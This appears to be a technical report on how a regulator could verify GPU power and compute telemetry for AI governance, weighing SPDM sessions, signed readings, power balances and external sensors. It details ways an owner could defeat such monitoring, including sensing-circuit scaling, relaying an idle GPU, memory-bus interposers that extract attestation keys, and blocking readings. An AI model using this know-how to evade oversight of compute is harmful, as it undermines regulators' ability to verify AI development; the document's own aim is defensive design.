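Even an end-to-end session authenticates the GPU's readings only to the BMC. Both devices hold the same keys, so the BMC can forge any message the GPU could have sent, with a valid tag. If the owner controls the BMC, a recording of the session is not evidence of what the GPU reported.

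A GPU could instead sign each reading together with a nonce from the regulator, as it already does with its firmware measurements. Even someone who controlled both the BMC and the satellite controller could not then change the reading.

| | End-to-end session | Reading signed by the GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change a reading unnoticed after it leaves the GPU? | The BMC | Nobody |
| Who can check it? | The BMC, at the time | Anyone with the GPU's certificate, even years later |
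| Does it need a trusted BMC? | Yes | No |
| Extra data per reading | About 30 bytes | 96 to 4,627 bytes, depending on the signature |
| Is there a standard for it? | Yes | Not for power readings |

Even with signed readings, a dishonest BMC could understate a GPU's power by requesting 20 readings with the same nonce and forwarding only the lowest. A GPU's power can swing widely within a second, so the lowest of 20 might be far below the average. Signing the running energy total would avoid this, because the total never goes down between restarts and the BMC gains nothing by choosing among several values.

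The regulator's own computer could also be the far end of the session, with the BMC only forwarding messages. DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features Overview* (2025) lists protecting management traffic "over any transport" as a goal. With this setup, the regulator wouldn't have to trust the BMC, but it would need a continuous connection to every GPU. The recording still wouldn't convince a third party, because now the regulator could have forged it.

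The best choice depends on who controls the BMC. If the regulator has replaced it with a trusted device, as Petrie and Aarne propose, an end-to-end session is enough for routine monitoring. If the owner still controls it, only signed readings or a session with the regulator's own computer would help. Signed readings are also better evidence in a dispute between states, since both sides and any arbitrator can check them.

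### The cost on a slow bus

An I2C bus needs nine clock cycles to send a byte, eight for the bits and one for the acknowledgement. The time needed for extra data is therefore

time = 9 × number of bytes ÷ clock speed

I2C commonly runs at 100 kHz or 400 kHz, which gives these times:

| Extra data | Bytes | At 100 kHz | At 400 kHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session fields and tag | 30 | 2.7 milliseconds | 0.7 milliseconds |
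| Conventional signature (384-bit ECDSA) | 96 | 8.6 milliseconds | 2.2 milliseconds |
| Post-quantum signature (ML-DSA-87) | 4,627 | 0.42 seconds | 0.10 seconds |

Packet headers would add somewhat more, especially for the long signature, which needs many packets.

Protecting both the request and the reply takes 5.4 milliseconds at 100 kHz. If eight GPUs share one bus and each is read once a second, that comes to 43 milliseconds, or about 4 percent of the bus's time. When Alves and colleagues used SPDM to protect a virtual hard drive, encryption slowed long sequential reads and writes by several orders of magnitude. But a hard drive moves far more data than a sensor that sends a few bytes a second, so their result isn't a reason to leave power readings unprotected.

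Signing every reading can require more bus time than is available. ML-DSA is a signature method designed to resist quantum computers, which could break today's usual signatures if anyone built a large enough one. According to PQShield's *Post-quantum security in platform management*, SPDM 1.4 was the first version to support such methods, and it includes every security level of ML-DSA, of which ML-DSA-87 is the strongest. One GPU signing once a second with ML-DSA-87 would use 42 percent of a 100 kHz bus. Eight GPUs would need 3.3 seconds of bus time every second, and even at 400 kHz they would use 83 percent of the bus.

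A regulator could avoid this by having the GPU sign less often. The GPU could send its readings every second as usual and, once a minute, sign a hash of the last 60. Anyone with those 60 readings could recalculate the hash and check the signature. With eight GPUs on a 100 kHz bus, this would use less than 6 percent of the bus's capacity. Signing the energy total once an hour would add almost no load.

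Quantum computers are a bigger concern for signed readings than for sessions. The GPU's signature at the start of a session only has to resist forgery at that moment, but a signed reading may have to serve as evidence ten years later, when quantum computers might be able to forge older kinds of signature. It would therefore make sense to use the long signatures for occasional totals and the short tags for readings every second.

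### Checking that the right chips are connected

The Trusted Computing Group's draft of May 2026 is the closest thing to official guidance on interposers. It covers the bus between a processor and its TPM rather than a GPU's sideband link, and the group warns readers not to design products from it yet. But it addresses an adversary who has physical access and can read, change, block or redirect messages, and much of its solution would also apply to the GPU link.

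The group presents two techniques. The preferred one combines SPDM with DICE (the Device Identifier Composition Engine), a way of deriving a device's keys from both a secret in the chip and a fingerprint of its software. The technique works as follows:

1. A root of trust inside the processor takes a fingerprint of the start-up firmware and derives a key from it.
2. The firmware obtains the TPM's public key and has a fingerprint of it added to the processor's own certificate.
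3. The firmware opens an SPDM session with the TPM and sends the start-up measurements through it.
4. If the firmware detects that a message was lost or changed, it ends the session, and the processor can't use its key again until the next restart.

The second technique is a stopgap for hardware without SPDM. It keeps DICE but replaces the SPDM session with a protected TPM session, which the firmware sets up by encrypting a secret with the TPM's public key.

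Step 2 is needed because an interposer might connect the processor to a different TPM, giving the processor a secure session with the wrong chip. To detect this, a remote verifier compares two records. The processor's certificate shows which TPM the processor communicated with during start-up, and a *platform certificate* for the machine lists the serial number of the correct TPM's certificate. The verifier also checks that both chips' certificates lead back to manufacturers it trusts, and requires a response to a new nonce. The chips don't need to be paired beforehand, because the verifier checks whether they belong together.

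A governance controller could use the same method. Its certificate would include the public keys of the eight GPUs it has sessions with, and the regulator would compare these with a register of which GPUs belong in which server. If an owner substituted another genuine GPU, its key wouldn't match the register. The regulator would have to update the register after every repair, which would be a burden in a cluster of 12,400 GPUs, where routine faults would require frequent replacements.

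The group also recommends storing start-up measurements inside the processor's own root of trust, where no interposer can reach them. Its second choice is to store them in the TPM over a protected session. For similar reasons, signing a power reading inside the GPU would be preferable to protecting it on the way to another chip.

The draft's exclusions are important for a regulator. It doesn't cover

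- undiscovered flaws in the approved software
- attacks that open a chip's package or extract its root secrets
- interference with traffic inside a chip or between the processors of one machine
- attempts to block communication altogether.

These limits are reasonable for a company worried about tampering in its supply chain or by an intruder. But an owner with years of private access to the hardware could attempt every attack they exclude, including blocking communication, which takes hardly any skill.

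### Testing the protocol for flaws

In *Formal Analysis of SPDM*, Cremers, Dax and Naska built the first formal models of SPDM, covering the three modes of version 1.2.1. In a formal analysis, researchers precisely describe the messages and an attacker who controls the link. A computer program then searches for a sequence of messages that would break a security property, or proves that none exists. The proof assumes that the underlying cryptography is sound and that devices follow the protocol exactly. SPDM borrows many ideas from TLS 1.3, the protocol that secures most websites, but it handles the order and record of messages differently, so researchers couldn't simply rely on earlier proofs about TLS.

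The work on SPDM also uncovered a serious flaw in *mutual authentication*, in which the BMC and the device prove their identities to each other. SPDM can open a session using either certificates or a secret the devices already share. In DMTF's reference software, an attacker could start a session with the certificate method and finish it with the shared-secret method, skipping the step where it should have proved its identity. CVELogic's *CVE-2023-31127*, a public listing of the flaw, rates its severity 9.0 out of 10 and says the attacker must be on the same local link, as an interposer is.

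The developers fixed the software so that it rejects a session that begins one way and ends the other. Cremers, Dax and Naska later combined the different ways of opening a session in a single model and proved that the corrected protocol prevents such mixing. Analysing each way separately could easily miss such a flaw, because each is secure when used alone.

The flaw let an impostor pose as the BMC, not as the GPU, so it wouldn't by itself have allowed anyone to forge a power reading. It would have been more dangerous for a governance controller that sends commands, such as those to limit a GPU's power or renew its license, because the GPU might have accepted the impostor's commands. A regulator can reduce the risk by requiring GPUs to support only one way of opening a session.

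A proof about the protocol doesn't rule out errors in the code. AdaCore's *NVIDIA* (2023) describes how NVIDIA guarded against such errors in its own SPDM software. The two companies wrote about 3,000 lines of formal description, from which a tool generated 135,000 lines of code. A second tool then proved that the generated code never reads or writes outside its assigned memory. Boone and Moore both found memory errors of this kind in software that used a length supplied by another device without checking it. AdaCore sells tools for writing highly reliable programs, so it has an interest in praising the result, but a public version of the code is available for others to check.

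### Adding sessions to GPUs already in use

A firmware update could probably add protected readings to some GPUs. The H100 already has a permanent private key and can open an SPDM session with the driver, as Gu and colleagues describe. The update would have to offer a similar session over the sideband link and send sensor readings through it.

NVIDIA also has much of the necessary software. According to AdaCore, the code from its joint project with NVIDIA supports key exchange, attestation and the replacement of keys during a session. The code is under 35 kilobytes, and NVIDIA planned to build it into the firmware of processors it designs. AdaCore doesn't say whether these include the processor that answers a GPU's sideband requests. NVIDIA offers protected messages on request for its network products, which suggests that it can add the feature when a customer wants it, but the offer doesn't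 extend to GPUs.

Several things could still prevent an update. The processor that answers sideband requests might have too little free memory. It might also be unable to use the identity key, since Gu and colleagues report that only one security processor on the H100 can read it. In that case, the security processor would have to sign the key exchange for it. An older GPU without a permanent private key couldn't prove its identity, and an update couldn't give it a key as trustworthy as one from the factory. Only the manufacturers know how many of the GPUs now in use have these problems.

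The GPU's manufacturer, such as NVIDIA or AMD, would also have to sign the update, because a GPU normally runs only firmware with its maker's signature. Neither the owner nor a regulator can add the feature without the manufacturer. On a baseboard with a satellite controller, whoever signs that controller's firmware may also have to approve a change that lets it forward protected messages. The new BMC software would be the easiest part if the regulator supplies the BMC.

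A government with authority over the manufacturer could require the firmware update by law or make it a condition of an export license. A treaty partner would find the update harder to accept because it would be relying on firmware written and signed by a company in a rival country. It might want to inspect the source code and confirm that the signed version matches it.

The owner would then have to install the update, and might not want to. SPDM attestation would help because the GPU's signed report shows which firmware it is running. After a deadline, the controller could treat old firmware as a violation and should refuse unprotected readings. Repeated attestation could catch an owner who went back to the old version after an inspection.

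If all this worked, updating the firmware could be much faster than waiting years for new accelerators to replace the existing ones. Data-center operators already install GPU firmware updates during normal maintenance, so installation might take months. Most of the delay would come from persuading or compelling a few manufacturers to write, test and sign the update.

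## What can still be false when the link is authenticated?

An authenticated session shows that a reading came from a device holding the GPU's key and that nobody changed the reading in transit. But the reading may have been wrong before the GPU protected it, and the device with the key may not be the GPU that is doing the work. The owner can also stop the readings.

### A correct message with a wrong measurement

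A GPU die runs on roughly one volt, so at 700 watts it draws about 700 amps. Voltage regulators, which are separate components on the board, supply that current from an input of 12 volts or more. A sensing circuit outside the die has to measure the board's total power, because the total includes losses in the regulators and power used by parts that the die doesn't supply. The reading for the die alone might come from the regulators, or the GPU might estimate it by counting its own activity. Manufacturers publish little about which method they use for which value on data-center boards.

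If someone changes the sensing circuit so that it under-measures power, the firmware calculates a low figure and sends it with a valid authentication tag. Overclockers, who run consumer graphics cards beyond their rated limits, have long modified their cards this way.

| Reading | Where the measurement takes place | What an owner could change without touching the GPU's chip or firmware |
|---|---|---|
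| Total board power | A sensing circuit on the board | The circuit |
| Running energy total | Firmware, probably using the same circuit | The circuit |
| Die temperature | A sensor in the die | The real temperature, through the cooling |
| Utilization | Counters in the die | Only the work itself |

The simplest changes to a sensing circuit scale every reading by the same factor. A factor of 3/7 would make 700 watts look like 300, but a GPU that idles at 27 watts would then report about 12. A controller that compares this reading with the normal idle power for that GPU model could detect the change. The firmware also uses these readings to enforce the GPU's own power limit. With a limit of 700 watts, it wouldn't slow the chip down until the true power passed 1,600 watts, and the chip would probably overheat first.

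A signed energy total wouldn't expose a false power reading if the GPU calculates the total from the same sensor circuit, because both figures would be low by the same factor.

Temperature depends less on outside parts, but an owner can change it honestly, so to speak. In steady operation

die temperature = coolant temperature + power × thermal resistance

Suppose, for illustration, that the thermal resistance is 0.05 °C per watt and the coolant is at 40 °C. A GPU drawing 700 watts would settle at 75 °C and one drawing 300 watts at 55 °C. If the owner cooled the water to 20 °C, the 700-watt GPU would also settle at 55 °C, even with its sensor working perfectly. Changes in power draw are harder to disguise than steady levels, because a GPU's temperature rises by about 34 °C when it goes from idle to 700 watts and by about 14 °C when it goes from idle to 300 watts, whatever the coolant's temperature.

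Utilization doesn't share the weakness. To falsify it, an owner would have to alter the firmware or run different work.

Measurements that never leave the die are probably safer to rely on. Petrie and Aarne point out that signals inside the main chip are much harder for an attacker to modify, whether a dedicated guarantee processor or the chip's existing firmware uses them. A rule based on the die's own counts of operations or data moved would be harder to cheat than one based on board power. If a regulator relies on board power, any sealed enclosure should cover the sensing circuit as well as the controller, or the regulator should have a separate meter.

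### What measured firmware catches

Someone who controls the GPU's firmware can put any number into a message before protecting it. Attestation is the main defense against this. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works on the H100, based on experiments, patents and NVIDIA's open-source driver code. Each signed report has 64 records, which the verifier compares with lists that NVIDIA publishes. The key that signs the report depends partly on the firmware, and the verifier also checks with an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

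These checks should catch outdated firmware and altered firmware. They may even catch a physical attack on the GPU's signature check. Petrie and Aarne describe voltage glitching, in which an attacker disturbs a chip's power supply just as it checks a signature, so that the check wrongly passes. The altered firmware would then run, but it would still have a different fingerprint and lead to a different key, unless the attacker defeated the measurement too. (This follows from the design; it isn't an experimental result.)

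Measurements reveal less about firmware once it is running. An attacker who exploits a flaw in approved firmware may be able to change its behavior in memory without changing the code's fingerprint.

An owner might not need a flaw to falsify readings. In ordinary mode, an administrator on the main machine can freely change the GPU's control registers, which hold its settings and status. Gu and colleagues tried to read all 4.2 million register locations on an H100 from the main machine. About 8 percent returned a nonzero value in ordinary mode, but only 1,042 locations did in confidential-computing mode. NVIDIA doesn't document most of these registers, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them affects power readings. A regulator has good reason to require confidential mode and to ask NVIDIA what the remaining 1,042 locations do.

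The regulator would also have to keep its list of approved firmware current. NVIDIA ships the firmware for the H100's management processor with its driver, which loads the firmware when the GPU starts, so each driver release can bring new fingerprints.

Satellite controllers are probably easier to compromise than GPUs, because they can run a large general-purpose system such as OpenBMC, with a web server. Attestation shows whether the controller runs software with known flaws, which lets a regulator enforce a deadline for patches. Restarting the controller at unpredictable times, and attesting it before accepting more readings, would remove malicious code that exists only in memory, but not a program that an attacker hides in saved settings, like the one Moore described. An end-to-end session is safer, because the satellite controller never holds the keys.

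### A genuine GPU that isn't doing the work

In a relay attack, the owner connects the controller to a genuine idle GPU while another GPU trains a model. Every authentication tag is valid, and every reading is true of the idle GPU. The certificate and the challenge prove which chip responded, but not that it is the one in the socket the controller is supposed to monitor.

An authenticated link can carry genuine evidence from a GPU in another machine. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) came close to demonstrating this in *TEE.fail*, where they presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. Two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no hardware protection. The team had first broken the attestation of the server's main processor, so this wasn't an attack on a sideband controller. Still, the GPU's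 evidence was genuine, and the check did not reveal that it came from another machine.

Processors with trusted execution environments (TEEs), which are protected areas such as Intel's SGX, have the same problem. In the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an engineer at Ritual, which is building a blockchain on TEEs, writes that anyone can run Google's published firmware in a basement and get an attestation that looks exactly like one from a Google data center.

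A register of keys limits what an owner can gain by relaying. If every socket has to present a different registered key, hiding 12,400 working GPUs takes 12,400 other GPUs to respond in their place. The working GPUs also have to be missing from the register, or the regulator would expect readings from them too. NVIDIA's certificate chain includes a certificate for the GPU's model, so a cheaper model probably couldn't pass as an H100.

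A GPU with failed computing units is useless for training, but its security processor may still answer authentication challenges. Large clusters produce failed GPUs regularly, so a regulator should collect them or watch their destruction instead of accepting the owner's word that they are gone.

A verifier can't tell from response times which socket a GPU is in. A signal travels about 20 centimeters in a nanosecond, so relaying a message to a rack 10 meters away and back adds about 100 nanoseconds. A single bit on a 100 kHz I2C bus takes 10,000 nanoseconds, and the time a GPU needs to produce a signature could easily vary by more than that. Timing works better over long distances. An extra millisecond allows a detour of at most 100 kilometers each way, which is precise enough for many rules about which country a chip is in. Distinguishing neighboring racks would require a special circuit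 in the GPU that responds within nanoseconds, which SPDM doesn't provide.

Physical sealing is more promising. An inspector could record a GPU's key, seal the GPU and controller in one enclosure, and sign a statement that the key belongs to the GPU in that enclosure. Enclosure quality matters more for a replacement BMC than for built-in hardware, which is harder to separate from the GPU. The owner would need an inspector present for many repairs.

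Intel has designed a similar signed statement for its processors, called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which a data center operator states that it controls a particular machine. A factory reset gives the machine a new identity, so old statements no longer apply. The Ritual engineer calls this the most important near-term development, although the software for it had not yet shipped. The endorsement is useful to a cloud customer who trusts the operator, but a regulator would need the inspector's signature instead, because the operator is the party under inspection.

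*Binding the session to the workload* would make the work depend on the attested GPU. The H100's confidential-computing session with the driver does part of this, because a different GPU wouldn't have the session's keys and couldn't read the work. However, the driver runs on the owner's machine, and the owner can send other work, unencrypted, to another GPU. To prevent that, a trusted component on the main data path would have to refuse traffic from any GPU without a valid session. This also supports Petrie and Aarne's preference for the network interface controller over the BMC.

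The hardware isn't quite ready for this either. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's multi-GPU mode for the H100 encrypts traffic over PCIe but not over NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, because encryption would slow NVLink down. They expected NVLink encryption in the next generation, Blackwell. Linux gained initial support for encrypting the PCIe link itself only in February 2026.

*TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal, July 2026 draft) proposes a standard format for reporting that a processor, a virtual machine and its GPUs belong together, to prevent components from being substituted. Under the draft, a customer releases secrets, such as the key to an encrypted model, only if every component passes. That gives the customer leverage over the operator. A regulator who only reads telemetry lacks this leverage because they have no secret to withhold and the owner already has the model.

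### Keys taken from a machine in the owner's hands

An owner who extracts a GPU's private key could use it on a small computer to imitate the GPU and report any power reading, without needing an idle GPU to answer challenges. Nobody has publicly shown that a data-center GPU's identity key can be extracted, but researchers extracted comparable keys from server processors in 2025.

They did so by placing an interposer between the processor and its memory. These processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted bytes. An observer can recognize repeated values and sometimes work out what they are. Chuang and colleagues call this a step back from Intel's earlier design for personal computers, which avoided the weakness but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. The newer design protects up to a terabyte.

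The three studies differed in what they could do:

- *WireTap* read encrypted memory on an older generation of Intel servers. The Ritual engineer puts the equipment at under $1,000 and the time to obtain a signing key at under 45 minutes.
- *Battering RAM* could also alter memory, according to a summary of Ars Technica's *Intel and AMD trusted enclaves, the backbone of network security*. An attacker could use it to corrupt data or plant a backdoor.
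- *TEE.fail* extended WireTap's method to DDR5, the memory in current servers.

In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's own system rated as fully up to date. These keys let them sign false reports about software running without any protection. On AMD's newest server processors, they extracted a program's signing key from a protected virtual machine, but that doesn't by itself let anyone forge AMD's attestation. Their interposer cost under $1,000 in second-hand parts, while earlier work had estimated about $170,000 for such equipment.

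The Ritual engineer puts the time required at about 15 minutes, while the description in Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* puts it at three. According to that description, the attacker must also control the operating system's kernel, which an owner can do.

Neither Intel nor AMD offered a fix. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel restates its position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigations, for the same reason. Chuang and colleagues report that a microcode update can't change the encryption on existing chips.

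This position makes sense for ordinary cloud customers. As the Ritual engineer points out, a stranger can't get past a Google data center's armed guards and biometric locks to attach an interposer. An insider would need equipment and probably accomplices, any of whom might talk. Under a governance scheme, though, the attacker may be the owner, who employs the guards.

The damage is greatest for governance software that runs on a server's main processor. Petrie and Aarne, writing before these studies, called such software the most straightforward option for third parties and suggested using TEEs to provide evidence that it was running unaltered. On the affected processors, an owner with physical access can now forge that evidence. A controller with its own security chip doesn't necessarily share the flaw, but its designers should check whether its keys ever pass through external memory.

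GPU evidence has held up better. The TEE.fail team reused a genuine NVIDIA attestation instead of extracting a GPU's key. The H100's memory is in the same package as the die, so there is no memory slot for an interposer. Gu and colleagues say that opening the package would be difficult and would probably destroy the chip. NVIDIA's threat model excludes such attacks, and Gu and colleagues noted in their earlier paper that the GPU doesn't encrypt its memory. An owner with thousands of GPUs could afford to ruin some while learning to open the package.

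The harm a stolen key can do depends largely on how many devices it can represent. Secret Network, a blockchain that Chuang and colleagues also attacked, shares a single master key among all its validating machines, so breaking into one machine gave them the key for the whole network. If every GPU has its own key, as the H100 does, an owner has to extract a separate key for each GPU they want to imitate. For the same reason, a regulator should avoid putting a shared secret in its controllers, even if it would make updates easier.

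Keys might also leak without a physical attack. The Ritual engineer argues that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root secrets of the processors they sell, and that a government could compel them to hand these over. The engineer calls this speculative, but it would matter a great deal to a treaty partner whose rival has legal authority over the chipmaker. The same question applies to NVIDIA.

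### When the readings stop

An owner can still block an authenticated link, and the threat model for GPU confidential computing excludes attacks on availability. Gu and colleagues found that the H100's protected command channel to its management processor encrypts the commands but leaves the queue's position markers exposed. Someone who controls the main machine could use those markers to repeat, reorder or omit commands without decrypting them.

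A regulator therefore has to decide how to treat missing readings. If every one counts as a violation, honest owners will constantly be in violation. A cluster of 12,400 GPUs, each read once a second, produces about 1.07 billion readings a day, so losing one in a million would mean more than 1,000 violations daily.

Some innocent failures would also affect many machines at once. Intel's attestation service, Trust Authority, relies on NVIDIA's verification service to check GPUs. If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Intel's returns an error and issues no attestation for that request. Thousands of honestly run servers could then seem to fail together to a controller that depended on Trust Authority, just as they would if an owner had cut the links to hide a training run.

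False alarms do even more damage if the controller responds by disabling the GPU, because losing one GPU can halt a training run across the whole cluster. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers might typically accept a cost increase of 1 to 2 percent, or 5 percent to satisfy regulations. Suppose each false alarm stops the run for half an hour. Keeping the lost time to 1 percent allows about 14 false alarms a month across 12,400 GPUs, or one per GPU every 72 years. Even a 5 percent loss allows only one per GPU every 14 years. Few data-center components are that reliable, so automatic shutdown after a short gap is unrealistic.

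Treating silence as a *fault* avoids these problems but lets the owner hide some computation. If the regulator tolerates gaps of 1 percent, the owner of 12,400 A100s could hide at most about 10<sup>23</sup> operations a month, a hundredth of the European threshold. The amount grows with the cluster. The owner of 200,000 GPUs, each three times as fast as an A100, could hide nearly 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations a month, about half the threshold. The regulator should also check whether gaps coincide, because a large training run needs many GPUs at the same time, while random faults usually affect a few machines at a time.

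A fairer rule would assume that a GPU ran at peak speed whenever its readings stopped, and count those operations against the owner's limit. A ten-minute gap on an A100 would add about 1.9 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations, which an honest owner would hardly notice. An owner who stopped the readings for a month to hide training would have a month of peak-speed operations counted. A signed energy total could later lower the count if it showed that the GPU had been idle, provided the regulator trusted the power sensor. The regulator wouldn't have to prove why the readings stopped, and the owner would have a reason to repair the link quickly.

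This still does nothing about a state that openly leaves an agreement and unplugs every controller. For that case, Petrie and Aarne suggest building licensing into the GPU's firmware and renewing the license only if there is evidence that the owner has followed the rules. An hour without readings would then cause no harm, but a GPU that continued to send none would stop working when its license ran out.

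The length of the license limits how much an owner can compute after cutting the link. With a 30-day license, 12,400 A100s could reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations before it expired. A seven-day license would limit them to about 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, and a one-day license to about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup>. With a one-day license, however, a two-day failure of the regulator's licensing service would shut down every compliant cluster.

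## Can independent measurements expose a false reading?

A meter that the owner doesn't control can easily expose a large falsification of a GPU's power reading, but a small one can pass for ordinary sensor error. All the electricity a GPU uses has to enter the server through its power supplies, so a regulator can compare the total power going in with the components' reported power. The comparison needs no cryptographic keys, and it works whether the false reading began at the sensor, on the link or in the BMC.

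### Balancing a server's power

In any server,

input power = GPU power + power used by everything else + conversion losses

"Everything else" includes the processors, memory, fans and network adapters. Conversion losses are the heat that power supplies give off as they convert the building's electricity to the lower voltages components need.

Suppose eight GPUs draw 700 watts each, and a regulator with a trusted meter on the server's input has already worked out the other two terms. The figures here are illustrative.

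| Watts | True readings | GPUs report 100 W each | GPUs report 5 percent too little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight GPUs | 5,600 | 800 | 5,320 |
| Everything else | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Conversion losses | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Expected total | 7,500 | 2,700 | 7,220 |
| Meter reading | 7,500 | 7,500 | 7,500 |
| Unexplained | 0 | 4,800 | 280 |

To explain 4,800 watts innocently, the owner would have to claim that the rest of the server was using more than four times its normal power, while a gap of 280 watts would be much easier to explain.

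Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, drew up a balance like this for a server with four H100s. Their calibrated laboratory meter contributed very little error. It was accurate to 0.07 percent of the reading plus 0.04 percent of its measuring range, which would come to about 12 watts on the 7,500-watt server.

The power used by the rest of the server was much harder to determine. When the machine was idle, Kocher and colleagues subtracted the reported power of the processors, memory and GPUs from the meter reading, and 783 watts remained. With a program that stressed the processors and memory, the remainder rose to 941 watts. It includes fan power and conversion losses, which they didn't measure separately. An ordinary change in the processors' work could therefore shift the remainder by 158 watts, more than half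 of the 280 watts the regulator is looking for. Misjudging the power supplies' efficiency by one percentage point would add about 75 watts of error on the 7,500-watt server.

Calibration reduces the error in a power estimate but doesn't eliminate it. Code Carbon, a popular tool for estimating the energy that software uses, assumed that the server's memory drew 750 watts when it drew 12. Its estimate of the whole server's consumption was off by up to 10.3 percent. Kocher and colleagues replaced its assumptions with measurements from a similar workload, which reduced the largest error to 6.6 percent. An error of that size on the 7,500-watt server would be 495 watts.

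### The accuracy of honest readings

The GPU's own sensor adds error too. NVIDIA's documentation used to list the sensor as accurate to within 5 watts. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs and checked the ones they could physically reach against an external meter. They found that the error was proportional to the power, and usually within 5 percent. A 5 percent error at 700 watts is 35 watts per GPU, so eight GPUs with unaltered telemetry that all read 5 percent low could produce the same 280-watt gap as the falsification in the table.

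Unintentional errors probably wouldn't all be in the same direction, though. If eight independent errors were typically 35 watts each, their sum would typically be about 99 watts (35 times the square root of 8). Across 1,550 servers the errors should cancel further, so a cluster in which nearly every GPU read 5 percent low would deserve an inspection. But Yang and colleagues warn that cancellation isn't guaranteed, and a batch of GPUs with resistors from one supplier may well share an error.

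Each card's error also seems to be stable. Yang and colleagues attribute it mainly to the tolerance of the resistors in the sensing circuit, and on one RTX 3090 the reported and metered values fell almost exactly on a straight line. A regulator could therefore compare each GPU with a trusted meter once, correct its later readings, and treat a change in the slope as a sign of tampering or a failing part. The correction would remove a 5 percent falsification that was already present at calibration, and one that began later would be much easier to detect.

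The same study found that the sensor on the A100 and H100 covered only 25 of every 100 milliseconds. When Yang and colleagues ran a load on an A100 that repeated every 100 milliseconds, the sensor kept sampling the same part of the cycle, and the errors in measured energy had a standard deviation of up to 30 percent. Adding short delays to shift the load's timing brought this below 5 percent. A steady load doesn't have this problem, but a training run can, because it repeats the same steps.

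More recent tests have been mixed:

- Kocher and colleagues found that NVIDIA's command-line tool reported less energy than the meter. The median shortfall was 8.3 watt-hours for training runs that used about 67 on one GPU, and 12.2 for runs that used about 132 on four. Some of this may not be the sensor's fault, because they had to estimate the rest of the server's power and chose a figure they call a lower bound.
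- *PowerSensor3* (2025), which presents an open-source external sensor, found close agreement with the built-in readings of an AMD W7700. NVIDIA's instantaneous readings on an RTX 4000 Ada agreed reasonably well but were too slow to follow short bursts of work.
- Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, compared an L40 and a Quadro RTX 5000 with meters on the whole server. The two sets of readings had an almost perfect linear relationship, with a constant gap for the rest of the machine.

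The last result is encouraging for the energy balance because it suggests that the rest of a server can be quite predictable while the GPU does one kind of work. It is weaker evidence that the GPU readings were right, because a sensor that always reported three-sevenths of the true power would also produce a straight line. A regulator therefore has to check the line's slope as well.

The NVIDIA tests all took their readings through the operating system. The sideband reading probably comes from the same sensing circuit, but its averaging may differ. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) studies AMD's MI250X and MI300 data-center accelerators in Cray EX supercomputers, which have power sensors both on and off the chip. A second sensor is useful to a regulator if its readings arrive by a separate route.

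### A small bias over a month

Random errors shrink as readings accumulate. If every one-second reading had an independent error of 5 percent, averaging a month's 2.6 million readings would reduce it to about 0.003 percent. A bias doesn't shrink. The GPUs that understate their power by 280 watts hide

280 watts × 720 hours ≈ 202 kilowatt-hours

per server in a 30-day month. Across 1,550 servers, that is about 312 megawatt-hours.

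If the regulator converts energy into operations at a fixed rate, the compute estimate will also be 5 percent too low. The conversion is rough even with perfect readings, because the energy per operation varies. For 12,400 A100s running at full speed, 5 percent is about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations a month, or a twentieth of the European threshold. For 200,000 GPUs that are each three times as fast, it is about 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations a month, more than twice the threshold. The largest operators could therefore hide a regulated training run within the sensor's normal error.

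A regulator with a trusted meter could estimate the GPUs' power use without relying on their own readings. It could subtract a conservative minimum for the rest of the server from the metered total and attribute the remainder to the GPUs. This would somewhat overstate an honest owner's use, but owners could no longer gain by falsifying the GPU readings.

### What the balance leaves untested

The balance checks only total power. It can't check a GPU's identity, temperature or utilization, and it can't show which of the eight GPUs did the work. If one GPU drew 700 watts and another 100, an owner could swap the two readings without changing the total.

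Even a correct power reading does not measure how much useful computing took place. Enskat and Wiesner measured *model FLOPs utilization* (MFU), the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into a model's necessary calculations. When an A100 trained on one example at a time, MFU was 0.4 percent and power was 189 watts. With 128 examples at a time, MFU rose 70-fold, to 28.1 percent, but power rose only about 60 percent, to 307 watts.

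The other terms in the power balance can also be false. An owner could cover a 280-watt gap by overstating the processors' power, since those readings come from the owner's machine too. An unmetered cable to the server would defeat the balance, because the power it supplied would not be measured.

Server power supplies often measure their own input and report it to the BMC. The supply has its own sensing circuit, so its reading could expose a modified circuit on a GPU board, but it doesn't replace an external meter. Power supplies normally report over PMBus, a set of power-management commands that runs on SMBus, and these messages aren't authenticated with a secret key either. If the supply and the GPUs share a bus, one interposer could lower both sets of readings so that they stay consistent. Even with separate buses, a program on the BMC could do the same. A second reading is useful against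 an owner only if it comes from a separate sensor and reaches the regulator by a path the owner can't alter.

### Sensors that the regulator installs

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes attaching external sensors to AI hardware to record analog quantities such as power, temperature or electromagnetic emissions. Secure chips elsewhere would analyze the results. The best place for the sensors depends on how much error the regulator can accept.

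| Position | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The whole data center | A few standard electricity meters may be enough | The regulator has to subtract cooling, processors and network equipment |
| The power distribution unit that feeds a server or rack | The servers need no changes | The regulator still has to subtract everything except the GPUs |
| Each AI chip | The smallest error | Someone may have to redesign the server to fit a sensor between each chip and its power supply |

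Baker and colleagues estimate that monitoring every data-center AI chip could require millions of devices. One sensor per rack would take far fewer.

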